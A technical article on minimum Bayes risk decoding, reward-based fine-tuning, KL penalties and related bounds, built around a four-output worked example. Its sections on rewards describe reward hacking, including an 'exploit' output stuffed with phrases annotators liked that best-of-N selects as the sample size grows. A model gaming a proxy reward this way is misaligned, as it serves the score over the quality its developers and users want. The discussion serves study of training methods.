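# Minimum Bayes risk and reward maximisation in fine-tuning language models

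## Expected loss, reward and the reference model

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding is a rule for choosing one output from a probabilistic model of text. It picks the output with the lowest expected error over everything the model might have produced, rather than the output with the highest probability. In practice, a program samples dozens or hundreds of outputs, compares each with the others, and keeps the one that is most similar to the rest on average. Speech recognition researchers worked on such rules in the late 1990s, and others now use them to get better answers from a language model without retraining it.

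In reward-based fine-tuning, developers score the model's outputs with a reward, often a learned estimate of what people prefer, and adjust the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Because a learned reward is imperfect, this training commonly includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The average agreement in MBR decoding is a single number for each output, so a developer can use it as a reward in training. It is also high for outputs that resemble what a given model usually writes, so a developer can use it to keep a second model close to the first.

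### Loss, utility and risk

A language model takes a prompt x and assigns a probability to every possible output y, one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy, π(y | x). The mathematics treats one prompt at a time, so π(y | x) can be shortened to π(y). The reference policy, π0, is a fixed policy used for comparison, usually the model before fine-tuning.

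Suppose somebody must commit to one output y, and the answer they ought to give is y'. A loss function L(y, y') puts a number on the mismatch. In speech recognition the usual loss counts the word insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate two transcripts. With y' in hand the choice would be trivial. Without it, the chooser can only average over what y' might be, weighting each possibility by its probability under some distribution p:

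R(y) = E_{y'∼p}[L(y, y')] = Σ_{y'} p(y') L(y, y')

This average is the Bayes risk of y, and the MBR output is the y that minimises it. The distribution p is the evidence distribution. *Segmental Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Goel, Kumar and Byrne, 2004) used this name for the probabilities over possible transcripts.

Work on text generation mostly speaks of utility, which is loss with the sign reversed: u(y, y') = −L(y, y'). Then E[L] = −E[u], and whichever output has the smallest expected loss has the largest expected utility. Setting u = 1 − L works just as well, since the constant raises every score by the same amount. The MBR score of an output is its expected utility:

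s(y) = E_{y'∼p}[u(y, y')]

The order of the two arguments can matter. BLEU, a translation metric that counts shared word sequences, gives different values when the candidate and the reference translation are swapped. In *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) mixed in the reversed comparison on twelve translation test sets. With BLEU as the utility, results got steadily worse as they gave the reversed comparison more weight. Here y is always the output being judged, and y' is the one that stands in for the right answer.

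### Estimating the score from samples

Nobody can compute s(y) exactly for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. The practical version draws N outputs y'₁, …, y'_N from the evidence distribution and takes the plain average:

s(y) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ u(y, y'ᵢ)

This formula uses the model's own samples as references instead of human-written answers, so the literature calls these samples pseudo-references. Usually the same N samples are also the candidates, so the program makes about N² comparisons, including one of each candidate with itself. If every output has utility 1 with itself, these self-comparisons add 1/N to every candidate's score and don't change the ranking.

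Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, point out that the evidence should cover as much of the distribution as possible, while the candidates should come from its better part, so using separate samples for each often helps. There is no tractable way to average raw sentences, so the rule can only return something that a sampler has already produced. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) contrasts this with structured outputs, for many of which one can compute the risk-minimising answer directly, even if no sample contained it.

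In *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) separate two approximations in the estimate. Practitioners use the model's distribution in place of the ideal evidence distribution, which is the one people's own answers come from, and then approximate the model's distribution with a finite sample. For utilities that are inner products of text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), they prove a bound on the expected utility that can be lost through the two approximations together. The sampling part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, so halving it takes about four times as many samples. The other part is a multiple of the distance between the model's distribution and the human one, and more sampling doesn't reduce it.

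### Four outputs

A small example makes the rule concrete. For some prompt the reference policy can produce four outputs. A1 and A2 are paraphrases of each other, with probabilities 0.30 and 0.25. B gives a different answer and has probability 0.40. C is an oddity with probability 0.05. Utility is 1 for an output with itself, 0.9 between A1 and A2, and 0.1 for every other pair. With the reference policy as the evidence distribution, the scores are:

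- s(A1) = 0.30 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.570
- s(A2) = 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.565
- s(B) = 0.30 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.40 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.460
- s(C) = 0.30 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.40 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145

B is the most probable output, but MBR decoding picks A1 because the two paraphrases have a combined probability of 0.55 and each has nearly the maximum utility when scored against the other.

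Sampling noise can change this ranking. The gap between A1 and B is 0.11, and with 100 samples the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.085, so B ranks above A1 roughly one time in ten. With 400 samples, that happens about one time in two hundred. A1 and A2 are only 0.005 apart, so they will often swap places, but this hardly matters because they mean almost the same thing.

### Exact match and the majority vote

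Suppose the utility is 1 if y and y' are identical and 0 otherwise. Every term of the sum vanishes except the one where y' = y, so s(y) = p(y). The MBR output is then the most probable output, and the sampled version picks the output that appears most often among the samples. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding, which picks the most probable output, is therefore the special case of MBR decoding with exact-match utility. In the example, MAP decoding picks B because the paraphrases divide the probability of their shared meaning.

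The strict utility makes more sense for short final answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, in which a model writes out its reasoning several times for the same question and a program returns the most common final answer. With 40 samples per question, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, to 74.4%, from 56.5% with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. Bertsch and colleagues show that this majority vote is MBR decoding with a utility of 1 whenever two outputs share a final answer. If A1 and A2 both end in the same number, that number wins the vote by 0.55 to 0.40.

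*Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, a 2025 paper on the same method, describes the vote shares as an estimate of the model's distribution over answers. More samples therefore help identify the answer the model gives most often, but they don't make that answer correct. The vote also needs answers that a program can match exactly, and Wang and colleagues note that open-ended text would need another measure of agreement between outputs. A graded utility, such as the 0.9 between A1 and A2, is one such measure.

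### From speech recognition to language models

The minimum Bayes risk rule arose in speech recognition because recognisers chose the most probable sentence, while the field graded them on the number of wrong words. Stolcke, Konig and Weintraub (1997), in *Explicit Word Error Minimization in N-best List Rescoring*, showed that this choice was not optimal for that measure and gave an algorithm that minimised expected word error directly. Goel and Byrne (1999), in *Task dependent loss functions in speech recognition*, pursued the same idea for any performance measure that can serve as a loss. Later papers usually cite Goel and Byrne (2000), *Minimum Bayes-risk automatic speech recognition*, for the method.

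Kumar and Byrne (2004), in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*, extended the method to translation. They rescored a baseline system's 1,000 best translations of each Chinese sentence under several losses, some based on matching words and one on grammatical structure. They described the result as a consensus translation, the one closest on average to all the likely ones. They also objected to MAP decoding because its loss penalises a good translation that differs from the reference by one word as heavily as a hopeless one.

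Neural translation systems at first made little use of these ideas. They approximated MAP decoding with beam search, which keeps a handful of high-probability partial sentences and extends them word by word. This worked well, but a more thorough search often produced worse translations, and the most probable translation was frequently the empty string.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued that the problem lay more in the decision rule than in the models. They trained systems to translate between English and German, Nepali and Sinhala, and drew 1,000 samples per sentence. On test text for Nepali and Sinhala, which had little training data, the samples together covered less than 1% of the probability on average, and they included the beam search output for fewer than one sentence in ten. When no single translation holds a meaningful share of the probability, which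 one is most probable is close to accidental. The samples still resembled human translations in length and word choice, so a decision rule could use what they had in common.

Their test of MBR decoding used 30 samples and METEOR, a metric that compares a translation with a reference. On the test sets, MBR decoding averaged 28.8 points, against 28.6 for beam search and 22.4 for a single random sample. MBR decoding scored clearly higher than beam search when translating into Nepali and Sinhala, slightly lower when translating out of them, and two to three points lower between English and German. METEOR was both the utility and the evaluation metric, which favours MBR decoding because the method helps most on whichever metric it uses as its utility. These modest results persuaded people mainly because MBR decoding had come so close to beam search with only 30 samples and a simple metric.

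Utility functions later improved. *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks* (Jinnai, 2026) reports that sampling-based MBR decoding has outperformed beam search in many text-to-text tasks. But beam search was still the dominant approach in speech recognition, where MBR decoding began.

### Rewards and distances

*Reward-based fine-tuning* starts from a reward R(y), a score for a single output. In the common arrangement people compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a reward model that predicts their preferences. That model supplies the proxy reward, the score that training actually optimises. The true reward is the quality it is meant to stand for, which nobody can measure at scale. In the form that Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, give for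 it, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E_{y∼π}[R(y)] − β KL(π‖π0)

The penalty weight β sets how strongly the second term keeps π close to the reference policy. The best policy under this objective is the reference policy with its probabilities shifted towards high-reward outputs.

*Best-of-N* uses a proxy reward without any training. It samples N outputs from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. It resembles MBR decoding, but its scorer is a function of one output, R(y), while MBR decoding uses a function of two, u(y, y'). *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods directly, using a judge model trained to grade answers that works with or without a reference answer. Across five Llama chat models with 30 candidates each, best-of-N raised the average win rate on AlpacaEval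 2.0 by 1.7 points over greedy decoding, and MBR decoding with the same judge raised it by 3.6. Apparently the judge grades more reliably when it has another answer to compare against, even one from the same chat model.

*Reward hacking* occurs when the proxy reward rises while the true reward stagnates or falls. It requires no intent, because an optimiser that searches hard for high scores will find outputs that the reward model overrates, if any are within reach. Jinnai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, which is about the rate at which human annotators disagree. Best-of-N then gave worse results once N exceeded 16. They saw a similar decline beyond 32 samples with a reward model trained on little data.

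*KL divergence* (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π0(y))

The KL divergence is zero when the policies are identical and infinite if π can produce an output that π0 never would. In the example, with natural logarithms, a policy that always outputs A1 has a divergence of log(1/0.30) ≈ 1.20 from the reference policy, and one that always outputs C has log(1/0.05) ≈ 3.00. The formula uses only probabilities, so the divergence does not depend on whether two outputs are paraphrases or contradict each other.

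*Wasserstein distance* does take account of that. It treats probability as a quantity of earth to move from one pile to another, at a cost c(y, y') per unit, and it is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

W(π, π0) = min_μ Σ_{y,y'} μ(y, y') c(y, y')

Here μ(y, y') is the probability moved between y' and y, and its marginals must be π and π0. With c = 1 − u in the example, moving 0.10 of probability from A1 to its paraphrase A2 has a transport cost of 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.01, while moving it to B has a transport cost of 0.09. KL divergence from the reference ranks the two shifted policies in the opposite order, at 0.037 for the shift to A2 and 0.030 for the shift to B. The MBR score is also a transport cost of this kind, with the sign reversed.

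### The example with rewards

In this example, a reward model assigns proxy rewards of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 1.0 to the four outputs A1, A2, B and C. C is an exploit, perhaps a reply stuffed with phrases that the annotators tended to like, and its true reward is 0. For simplicity, we assume that the other three proxy rewards equal their true rewards.

| Output | Reference probability | MBR score | Proxy reward | True reward |
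|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.30 | 0.570 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A2 (paraphrase of A1) | 0.25 | 0.565 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.460 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C (exploit) | 0.05 | 0.145 | 1.0 | 0 |

Best-of-N returns C whenever the sample contains it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95^N. A single draw has an expected proxy reward of 0.515 and an expected true reward of 0.465. With two draws both improve, to 0.581 and 0.483, because the better honest answers are selected more often and C is still rare. With the reward model unchanged, increasing N further raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward, to 0.824 and 0.264 at N = 16 and to 0.985 and 0.023 at N = 64.

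MBR decoding avoids C because C resembles nothing else that the reference policy produces, not because C is bad. If C were an excellent answer that the policy produced only one time in twenty, its score would still be 0.145. If A1 and A2 were two wordings of a common mistake and B were correct, MBR decoding would still return A1.

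## When the MBR score is a reward

Each of the four outputs in the table has an MBR score and a proxy reward. A training algorithm could use either one as the reward, because it needs only one number per output. The MBR score can be that number as long as the evidence distribution stays fixed while the policy changes.

### Frozen evidence

Let q be a fixed evidence distribution, such as the reference policy before any training, and define the reward

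r(y) = E_{y'∼q}[u(y, y')]

This is the MBR score s(y) under another name. The expected reward of a policy π is then

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y)

The rewards r(y) in this sum don't depend on π, so J is linear in the policy's probabilities. Moving an amount ε of probability from output b to output a changes J by ε(r(a) − r(b)), whatever the other outputs' probabilities are. In the example, the reference policy has an expected reward of 0.5035. Moving 0.10 of probability from B to A1 adds 0.10 × 0.11 = 0.011, and moving another 0.10 adds another 0.011.

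J is a weighted average of the scores, so it cannot exceed the highest score, 0.570. It reaches that value only when all the probability is on A1. In general, putting all the probability on the highest-scoring output maximises J, and MBR decoding would return that same output if it could search every possible text. If several outputs tie for the highest score, any mixture of them also maximises J.

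MBR decoding and unpenalised training on a frozen MBR score therefore have the same target. Training won't quite reach it, because a network that gives every token some probability can only approach a point mass, and one set of parameters has to serve all prompts. The objective does not reward variety, so the best policy never produces A2, even though A2 scores only 0.005 less than A1.

The identity also holds for estimated scores. If a developer draws 100 comparison outputs once and keeps them, q is the distribution that gives each a weight of 1/100. The sampling error becomes a permanent part of the reward, and in the example there is about a one in ten chance that the best policy under this reward always outputs B. If the developer draws new comparison outputs from the same q at every step, each reward is noisy but correct on average, and the objective is still J even with a single comparison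 per step. If the comparisons come from the policy in training, the reward changes with every update and J is no longer linear.

### Any reward as an MBR score

Conversely, any reward R(y) can be written as an MBR score. If we set u(y, y') = R(y), averaging over y' changes nothing, so s(y) = R(y) for every evidence distribution. Best-of-N is then MBR decoding with a utility that does not depend on its second argument.

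Bertsch and colleagues grouped several methods under MBR decoding in this way, including self-consistency, range voting (in which every voter scores every candidate) and some ways of choosing among the outputs of several models. They did not include best-of-N, but *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues, 2025) cites them when it classes best-of-N as a variant of MBR decoding. *Quit While You're Ahead*, a 2026 paper on machine translation, instead defines a generic score for ranking candidates and presents the MBR score as one instance of it.

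Translation researchers often compare the two kinds of utility. A quality-estimation metric scores a translation from the source sentence alone, so it works like a reward model. *MBR and QE Finetuning* (2023) describes both methods as generating candidates and then choosing the best by a utility function. They differ in the utility and in the compute they need, because N candidates require N calls to a quality-estimation metric but about N² calls to a metric that compares pairs. For passages of several sentences, *Introducing the NewsPaLM MBR and QE Dataset* (2024) used quality estimation because two passages would not fit into BLEURT, a neural metric with a limit of 512 tokens, and MBR decoding with a metric that accepts longer inputs took too much compute.

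Every reward is an MBR score for some utility, so calling a reward an MBR score without specifying u and q does not restrict it. But if u measures similarity and has a maximum of 1, an output can score 1 only if it is maximally similar to everything in the evidence. This is why the exploit C has a low MBR score in the example despite its proxy reward of 1.0.

In one experiment, *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) reranks translations between English and German without this restriction, using two versions of COMET-QE, a quality-estimation metric. The chosen translations scored higher than those from beam search and MBR decoding on the quality-estimation metrics, but lower than those from beam search on most metrics that use a human reference. Some contained crucial errors or were unrelated to the source sentence. The paper suggests that the candidate list may have been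 partly at fault. It also notes that MBR decoding penalises samples that differ from the others, a "safety mechanism" that reranking lacks.

### Two averages

Written out in full, the expected reward contains two averages:

J(π) = Σ_y Σ_{y'} π(y) q(y') u(y, y')

The average over y is over the policy's outputs, and the average over y' is over the answers each output is compared with. They are easy to confuse because the literature uses "risk" for both. The Bayes risk of an output is an average over possible right answers with y fixed, while the risk of a model is an average over the model's outputs with the right answer fixed.

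| Method | Output y | Comparison y' |
|---|---|---|
| MBR decoding | The best candidate for each prompt | Samples from the model |
| Minimum risk training | An average over the policy's outputs | One human answer |
| Training on a frozen MBR score | An average over the policy's outputs | An average over a fixed distribution |

*Minimum risk training* is the best-known method of the second kind. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, applied it to a neural translation system. The usual training raises the probability of the human translation, word by word. It never exposes the model to its own mistakes, and it doesn't optimise the metrics that researchers use for evaluation. Minimum risk training instead minimises

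E_{y∼π}[L(y, y*)]

where y* is the human translation and L is a loss such as the negative of a sentence's BLEU score. Shen and colleagues illustrate it with three candidate translations whose losses are −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has a risk of −0.50. Shifting the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers the risk to −0.83, and the lowest possible value, −1.0, needs all the probability on the best candidate. The objective is linear in the policy, just as J is.

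The gradient multiplies each output's loss by the gradient of its log-probability, so training doesn't require differentiating BLEU. The sum over all translations is still too large to compute. Shen and colleagues drew 100 samples per sentence, removed duplicates, added the human translation, and weighted each one in proportion to its probability raised to the power α. The best value of α was 0.005, which makes the weights nearly equal. A translation a million times more probable than another gets only 7% more weight, so the training objective was quite far from the exact risk.

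Minimum risk training still raised BLEU by 5.2 to 7.2 points on five Chinese-English test sets and by about 1.5 points from English into French and German. The loss was based on BLEU, so the human comparison is more convincing. Two evaluators compared 100 pairs of translations without knowing which system had produced each one. One preferred minimum risk training in 54% of cases and the usual training in 22%, and the other preferred them in 53% and 25%. The choice of loss mattered a great deal. Training on translation edit rate, which counts the edits needed to reach the reference, improved that measure from 60.85 to 53.83 but lowered NIST, another word-overlap metric, from 8.26 to 6.02.

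If the loss is symmetric, the formula for minimum risk training is also the Bayes risk of the human answer y* under the policy. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* connects this quantity to Wasserstein distance. When there is a single right answer, there is only one way to move all of the model's probability onto it, so the Wasserstein distance is the average loss. Minimum risk training thus brings the policy closer to the human answer, while training on a frozen MBR score brings it closer to the centre of q.

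The same paper notes that the lowest Bayes risk over all outputs can't exceed the Bayes risk of the right answer. A high minimum therefore proves that the model is far from the right answer, but a low minimum doesn't prove that it is close. In the example, with L = 1 − u, the minimum is 0.43, and the expected loss is 0.54 if B is the right answer. A policy that always outputs A1 has a minimum Bayes risk of zero under its own distribution, but its loss against B is 0.9.

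### Model samples in place of human answers

The MBR score uses the model's samples in place of the human answer that minimum risk training needs for every prompt. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) says that most research on MBR decoding has focused on faster estimates and better utilities, and that few papers have considered whether the model is a good substitute for human answers.

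The evidence could come from a distribution other than the model's own. Language models give long texts low probability, so Bertsch and colleagues tried reweighting the evidence to favour longer outputs. On news summaries, normalising for length lowered ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a human summary, from 47.70 to 44.29. On Romanian-English translation, it lowered BLEU from 33.56 to 31.14. A milder correction did less damage but didn't improve the scores either. Bertsch and colleagues suspect that the reweighting made the estimates noisier, so the result doesn't show that the model's own distribution is the best source of evidence.

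Ichihara and colleagues give the most detailed account of what the substitution can cost. Write s_h(y) for the expected utility of y against human answers, s_m(y) for its expected utility against the model's distribution, and ŝ(y) for the average over n samples from the model. Let y* be the output with the highest s_h and ŷ the output with the highest ŝ. The regret is s_h(y*) − s_h(ŷ), the human-referenced utility lost by choosing ŷ. Adding and subtracting the other scores gives

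Regret = [s_h(y*) − s_m(y*)] + [s_m(y*) − ŝ(y*)] + [ŝ(y*) − ŝ(ŷ)] + [ŝ(ŷ) − s_m(ŷ)] + [s_m(ŷ) − s_h(ŷ)]

The middle bracket cannot be positive if y* is among the candidates, because ŷ has the highest estimated score. Dropping it leaves four terms: a sampling error and a mismatch between the model and people at each of y* and ŷ.

For utilities between 0 and 1, Ichihara and colleagues bound the sum. With probability at least 1 − δ,

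Regret ≤ 3√(log(1/δ)/n) + (36/n)√(d log d) + 2·WD(human, model)

Here δ is the chance of failure we accept, d is the dimension of the text embeddings (at least 4), and WD is the Wasserstein distance between the human and model distributions. The two terms containing n bound the sampling errors, and the Wasserstein term bounds the mismatches.

### Why more samples don't remove the mismatch

The Wasserstein term depends on a smoothness assumption. There must be a cost C such that

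|u(y, y') − u(y, y'')| ≤ C(y', y'')

for every output y. Replacing one comparison answer with a similar one may then change the utility only a little. To get from s_h(y) to s_m(y), one moves probability from human answers to model answers, and each unit moved changes the score by no more than its cost. The cheapest plan gives |s_h(y) − s_m(y)| ≤ WD(human, model). The bound uses this inequality once at y* and once at ŷ, hence the factor of 2. Any bounded utility satisfies the assumption if C is large enough, but a large C makes the distance large and the bound useless.

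Suppose people in the example give A1, A2, B and C with probabilities 0.15, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.05. The human-referenced score is then 0.730 for B and 0.315 for A1. Even with unlimited samples, MBR decoding on the model's distribution returns A1, for a regret of 0.415. This regret is the sum of the mismatch at B (0.270), the mismatch at A1 (0.255) and the middle bracket (−0.110). Matching the human distribution requires moving 0.30 of probability from the paraphrases to B, a distance of 0.9, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.27 and the bound is 0.54.

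For training, the inequality for a single output may be more useful than the regret bound. It holds for every y, so the expected reward of any policy under q = model differs from its expected human-referenced score by at most the Wasserstein distance, however far the policy has moved. A learned reward model has no such guarantee. But s_h measures agreement with the answers people usually give, which is not quite the same as human judgement. An excellent answer that few people think of would score low.

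### Inner products and sampling error

The terms that shrink with n depend on a stronger assumption, that the utility is an inner product of embeddings:

u(y, y') = α(y)·α(y')

where α(y) is the embedding of y. The expected utility of any output is then α(y)·μ, where μ is the average embedding under the evidence distribution. Sampling replaces μ with an estimate, and the error in that one vector controls the errors in all the scores at once. When utilities lie between 0 and 1, no embedding is longer than 1, and the average length of the error in μ is at most 1/√n. The two sampling errors together therefore average at most 2/√n, or 0.2 with 100 samples, whatever the value of d.

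This direct argument gives a more useful figure than the published bound. For embeddings with 768 dimensions, a common size, the second term of the bound is about 2,570/n. Since regret can't exceed 1, the theorem is uninformative for fewer than about 2,570 samples. The 1/n rate of that term also seems too fast, because the numerator in the textbook result that Ichihara and colleagues use contains the length of a vector of n utilities, which can grow as √n. The overall rate is 1/√n in either case.

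Among the utilities that fit, Ichihara and colleagues list inner products of sentence embeddings and the F1 version of BERTScore, which compares texts by the embeddings of their words. They say that COMET and MetricX, two leading neural translation metrics, do not fit because their training combines comparison with a reference and quality estimation. Part of the score therefore behaves like a reward that ignores y'. Another reason is that an inner product is symmetric, whereas COMET, like BLEU, depends on the order of its arguments, as Sakai and colleagues point out.

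Sampling still works for these metrics. If a program has N candidates and separately draws n comparison outputs, then for any utility between 0 and 1, standard probability bounds put all N estimated scores within √(log(2N/δ)/(2n)) of their exact values, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 candidates, 100 comparisons and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.195. This guarantee applies only to choosing among the N candidates, not to finding the best possible output.

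The published theorem has the same limitation, because the middle bracket is certain to be zero or negative only if y* is among the candidates. In practice the candidates are samples, and Eikema and Aziz found that samples may cover very little of the distribution, so the ideal output will often be missing. The true regret then includes a shortfall that the bound leaves out. Ichihara and colleagues checked their bounds in a simulation with 10,000 artificial outputs and d = 4, but acknowledge that they have not proved the bounds tight.

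### Training data and the wrong utility

Nobody can compute the Wasserstein distance between people and a language model over all texts, so Ichihara and colleagues replace the model with a stand-in that returns one of |D| human answers at random. The mismatch then shrinks in proportion to 1/√|D|. They regard this as an informal worst case, since real models should do better than the stand-in. This is doubtful as a guarantee because the analysis fixes one prompt, so |D| counts only human answers to that prompt, and a training set usually contains one or none. A real model has to generalise from other prompts, and more data may not remove a systematic error in how it does so.

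The bound so far assumes that u is the right utility. If the program uses an imperfect utility u' whose embeddings differ from the correct ones, Ichihara and colleagues add an error term, which they state as 2dα_err. Their proof has no factor of d. It gives the sum of the embedding errors at the two outputs, which is at most 2α_err if α_err is the largest error for any single output. Without embeddings, if u' is never more than e away from u, using it adds at most 2e to the regret. More samples or a better model would not reduce this term.

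The size of e depends on which outputs the method can reach. Decoding can only choose among texts that the model has sampled, while training can move the model towards any text that the utility overrates. Such errors occur even in decoding. Bertsch and colleagues cite work in which MBR decoding with BLEU favoured short sentences, and other work in which using COMET produced more mistakes in names and numbers, which the metric is not sensitive enough to. In a third study, the settings that gave the highest metric scores were not the ones people preferred.

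## The KL penalty and how far it lets a model move

A KL penalty changes where training on a frozen MBR score ends. For any reward r(y), the penalised objective is

J_β(π) = E_{y∼π}[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π0)

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). A reward model is accurate only near the outputs it learned from, and a model trained on reward alone can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The objective has an exact solution for any bounded reward and any β above zero, so we can calculate how far the best policy moves.

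### The best penalised policy

The solution is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward:

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π0(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why π* is optimal, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β log Z

When this expression replaces r(y) in the objective, the terms in π0 cancel, leaving

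J_β(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π* is the only maximiser. Raising the penalised objective is the same as lowering KL(π‖π*).

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives the same policy using calculus. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero for each output, with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the total probability at 1, gives log(π(y)/π0(y)) = r(y)/β plus a constant. Any output with zero probability under π0 also has zero probability under π*.

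KL(π‖π0) measures how far the policy has moved from its start, and KL(π‖π*) measures how far it still is from its target. Training begins with KL(π‖π0) at zero and lets it rise in order to bring KL(π‖π*) down. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) states the identity as a shortfall, J_β(π*) − J_β(π) = β KL(π‖π*). If β is 0.1 and a policy's objective is 0.01 below the best possible value, that policy is exactly 0.1 nats from π*. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.)

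### A softened MBR decision

With the MBR score as the reward, the best penalised policy is

π*(y) ∝ π0(y) exp(s(y)/β)

Only differences between scores matter, because a constant added to every reward cancels when we normalise by Z. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves this. For the four outputs of the running example, with the reference policy as frozen evidence, the optimum changes with β as follows.

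| β | A1 | A2 | B | C | Expected score | KL from π0 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.400 | 0.050 | 0.504 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.319 | 0.265 | 0.381 | 0.035 | 0.512 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.447 | 0.354 | 0.198 | 0.001 | 0.546 | 0.158 |
| 0.01 | 0.664 | 0.336 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.568 | 0.627 |
| Near zero | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.570 | 1.204 |

As β grows, the optimum tends to the reference policy. As β goes to zero, it tends to the MBR output or, if several outputs tie for the highest score, to a mixture of them in proportion to their reference probabilities. At intermediate values, it favours higher-scoring outputs but leaves some probability on the others. At β = 0.1, A1's score is 0.11 higher than B's, which multiplies its odds against B by exp(1.1) ≈ 3.0 and makes it more likely than B, despite B's higher reference probability. The paraphrases A1 and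 A2 differ in score by only 0.005, so the odds between them hardly change. Even at β = 0.01, A2 keeps a third of the probability, which it would lose without the penalty, while C's probability is almost zero.

Under the penalised objective, always returning the MBR output can be worse than not training. At β = 0.1, a policy that always outputs A1 gains 0.067 in expected score but incurs a penalty of 0.120. Its objective is 0.450, compared with 0.504 for the unchanged reference policy and 0.530 for π*.

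A developer can estimate much of this before training anything. Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, write the expected reward of the optimum as a ratio of two averages over the reference policy:

E_{π*}[r] = E_{π0}[r exp(r/β)] / E_{π0}[exp(r/β)]

Samples from π0 and their scores are enough to estimate both averages, and the logarithm of the denominator is log Z. The drift is then KL(π*‖π0) = E_{π*}[r]/β − log Z. When β is small, the estimates become unreliable because a few high-scoring samples dominate the averages. Gong and colleagues use the formula to predict a model's current performance on each prompt while it trains on automatically checked answers. At each step they choose the β between 0.01 and 5 that best fits the observed rewards. The chosen β generally fell during training, as expected of a model moving away from its reference towards the highest reward.

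A program can also sample from roughly this policy without training. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that draws n outputs from π0 and returns one with probability proportional to exp(r/β). The divergence between the method's output distribution and π* shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper bounds this divergence by sinh²(1/(2β))/n, which is 344 nats at β = 0.1 and n = 16, too loose to be useful. The paper's finer bound uses the spread of exp(r/β) under the reference policy and gives 0.016 nats for the MBR scores in the example.

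### The Bayesian reading

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which a posterior is proportional to a prior times a likelihood. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) takes the reference policy as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood, which makes π* the posterior. In the example, the prior odds of A1 against B are 0.30 to 0.40, or 0.75. The likelihood ratio is 3.0, so the posterior odds are 0.75 × 3.0 = 2.25.

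The derivation assumes that each output y meets some standard with probability exp(r(y)), so rewards must be zero or negative. If r(y) is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, then π* with β = 1 is the reference policy π0 conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Z is the probability that a random output of π0 meets the standard. The training objective is a lower bound on log Z, and the gap between them is KL(π‖π*). Statisticians call this way of fitting a tractable distribution to a posterior variational inference.

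The reading explains why the penalty has this form, and why penalised training can keep the variety of the original model. Korbak and colleagues argue that collapse onto one output is a fault of the unpenalised objective even when the reward is perfect, because nobody wants a language model that can write only its best sentence. They concede in a footnote that one may want only the best output for translation or summarisation, but argue that even then a full distribution lets people measure the model's uncertainty and apply better decision rules. Their examples are MBR decoding and self-consistency, which have nothing to compare if the model has collapsed onto one answer.

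One can still object that if variety is valuable, the reward should include it. Staying close to the starting model, π0, is a crude substitute for rewarding variety directly, because that model's variety includes its errors. Someone who wants a system to act well, rather than represent a range of plausible texts, has less reason to treat π0 as a prior worth preserving.

Korbak and colleagues also separate the choice of target distribution from the method of approximating it, such as training a network or sampling. For example, if a chatbot must never swear, the target is π0 restricted to texts without swear words. A filter can sample from this target exactly by discarding any output that contains a swear word and generating another. A failure can therefore come from a badly chosen target or from a poor approximation to a good one.

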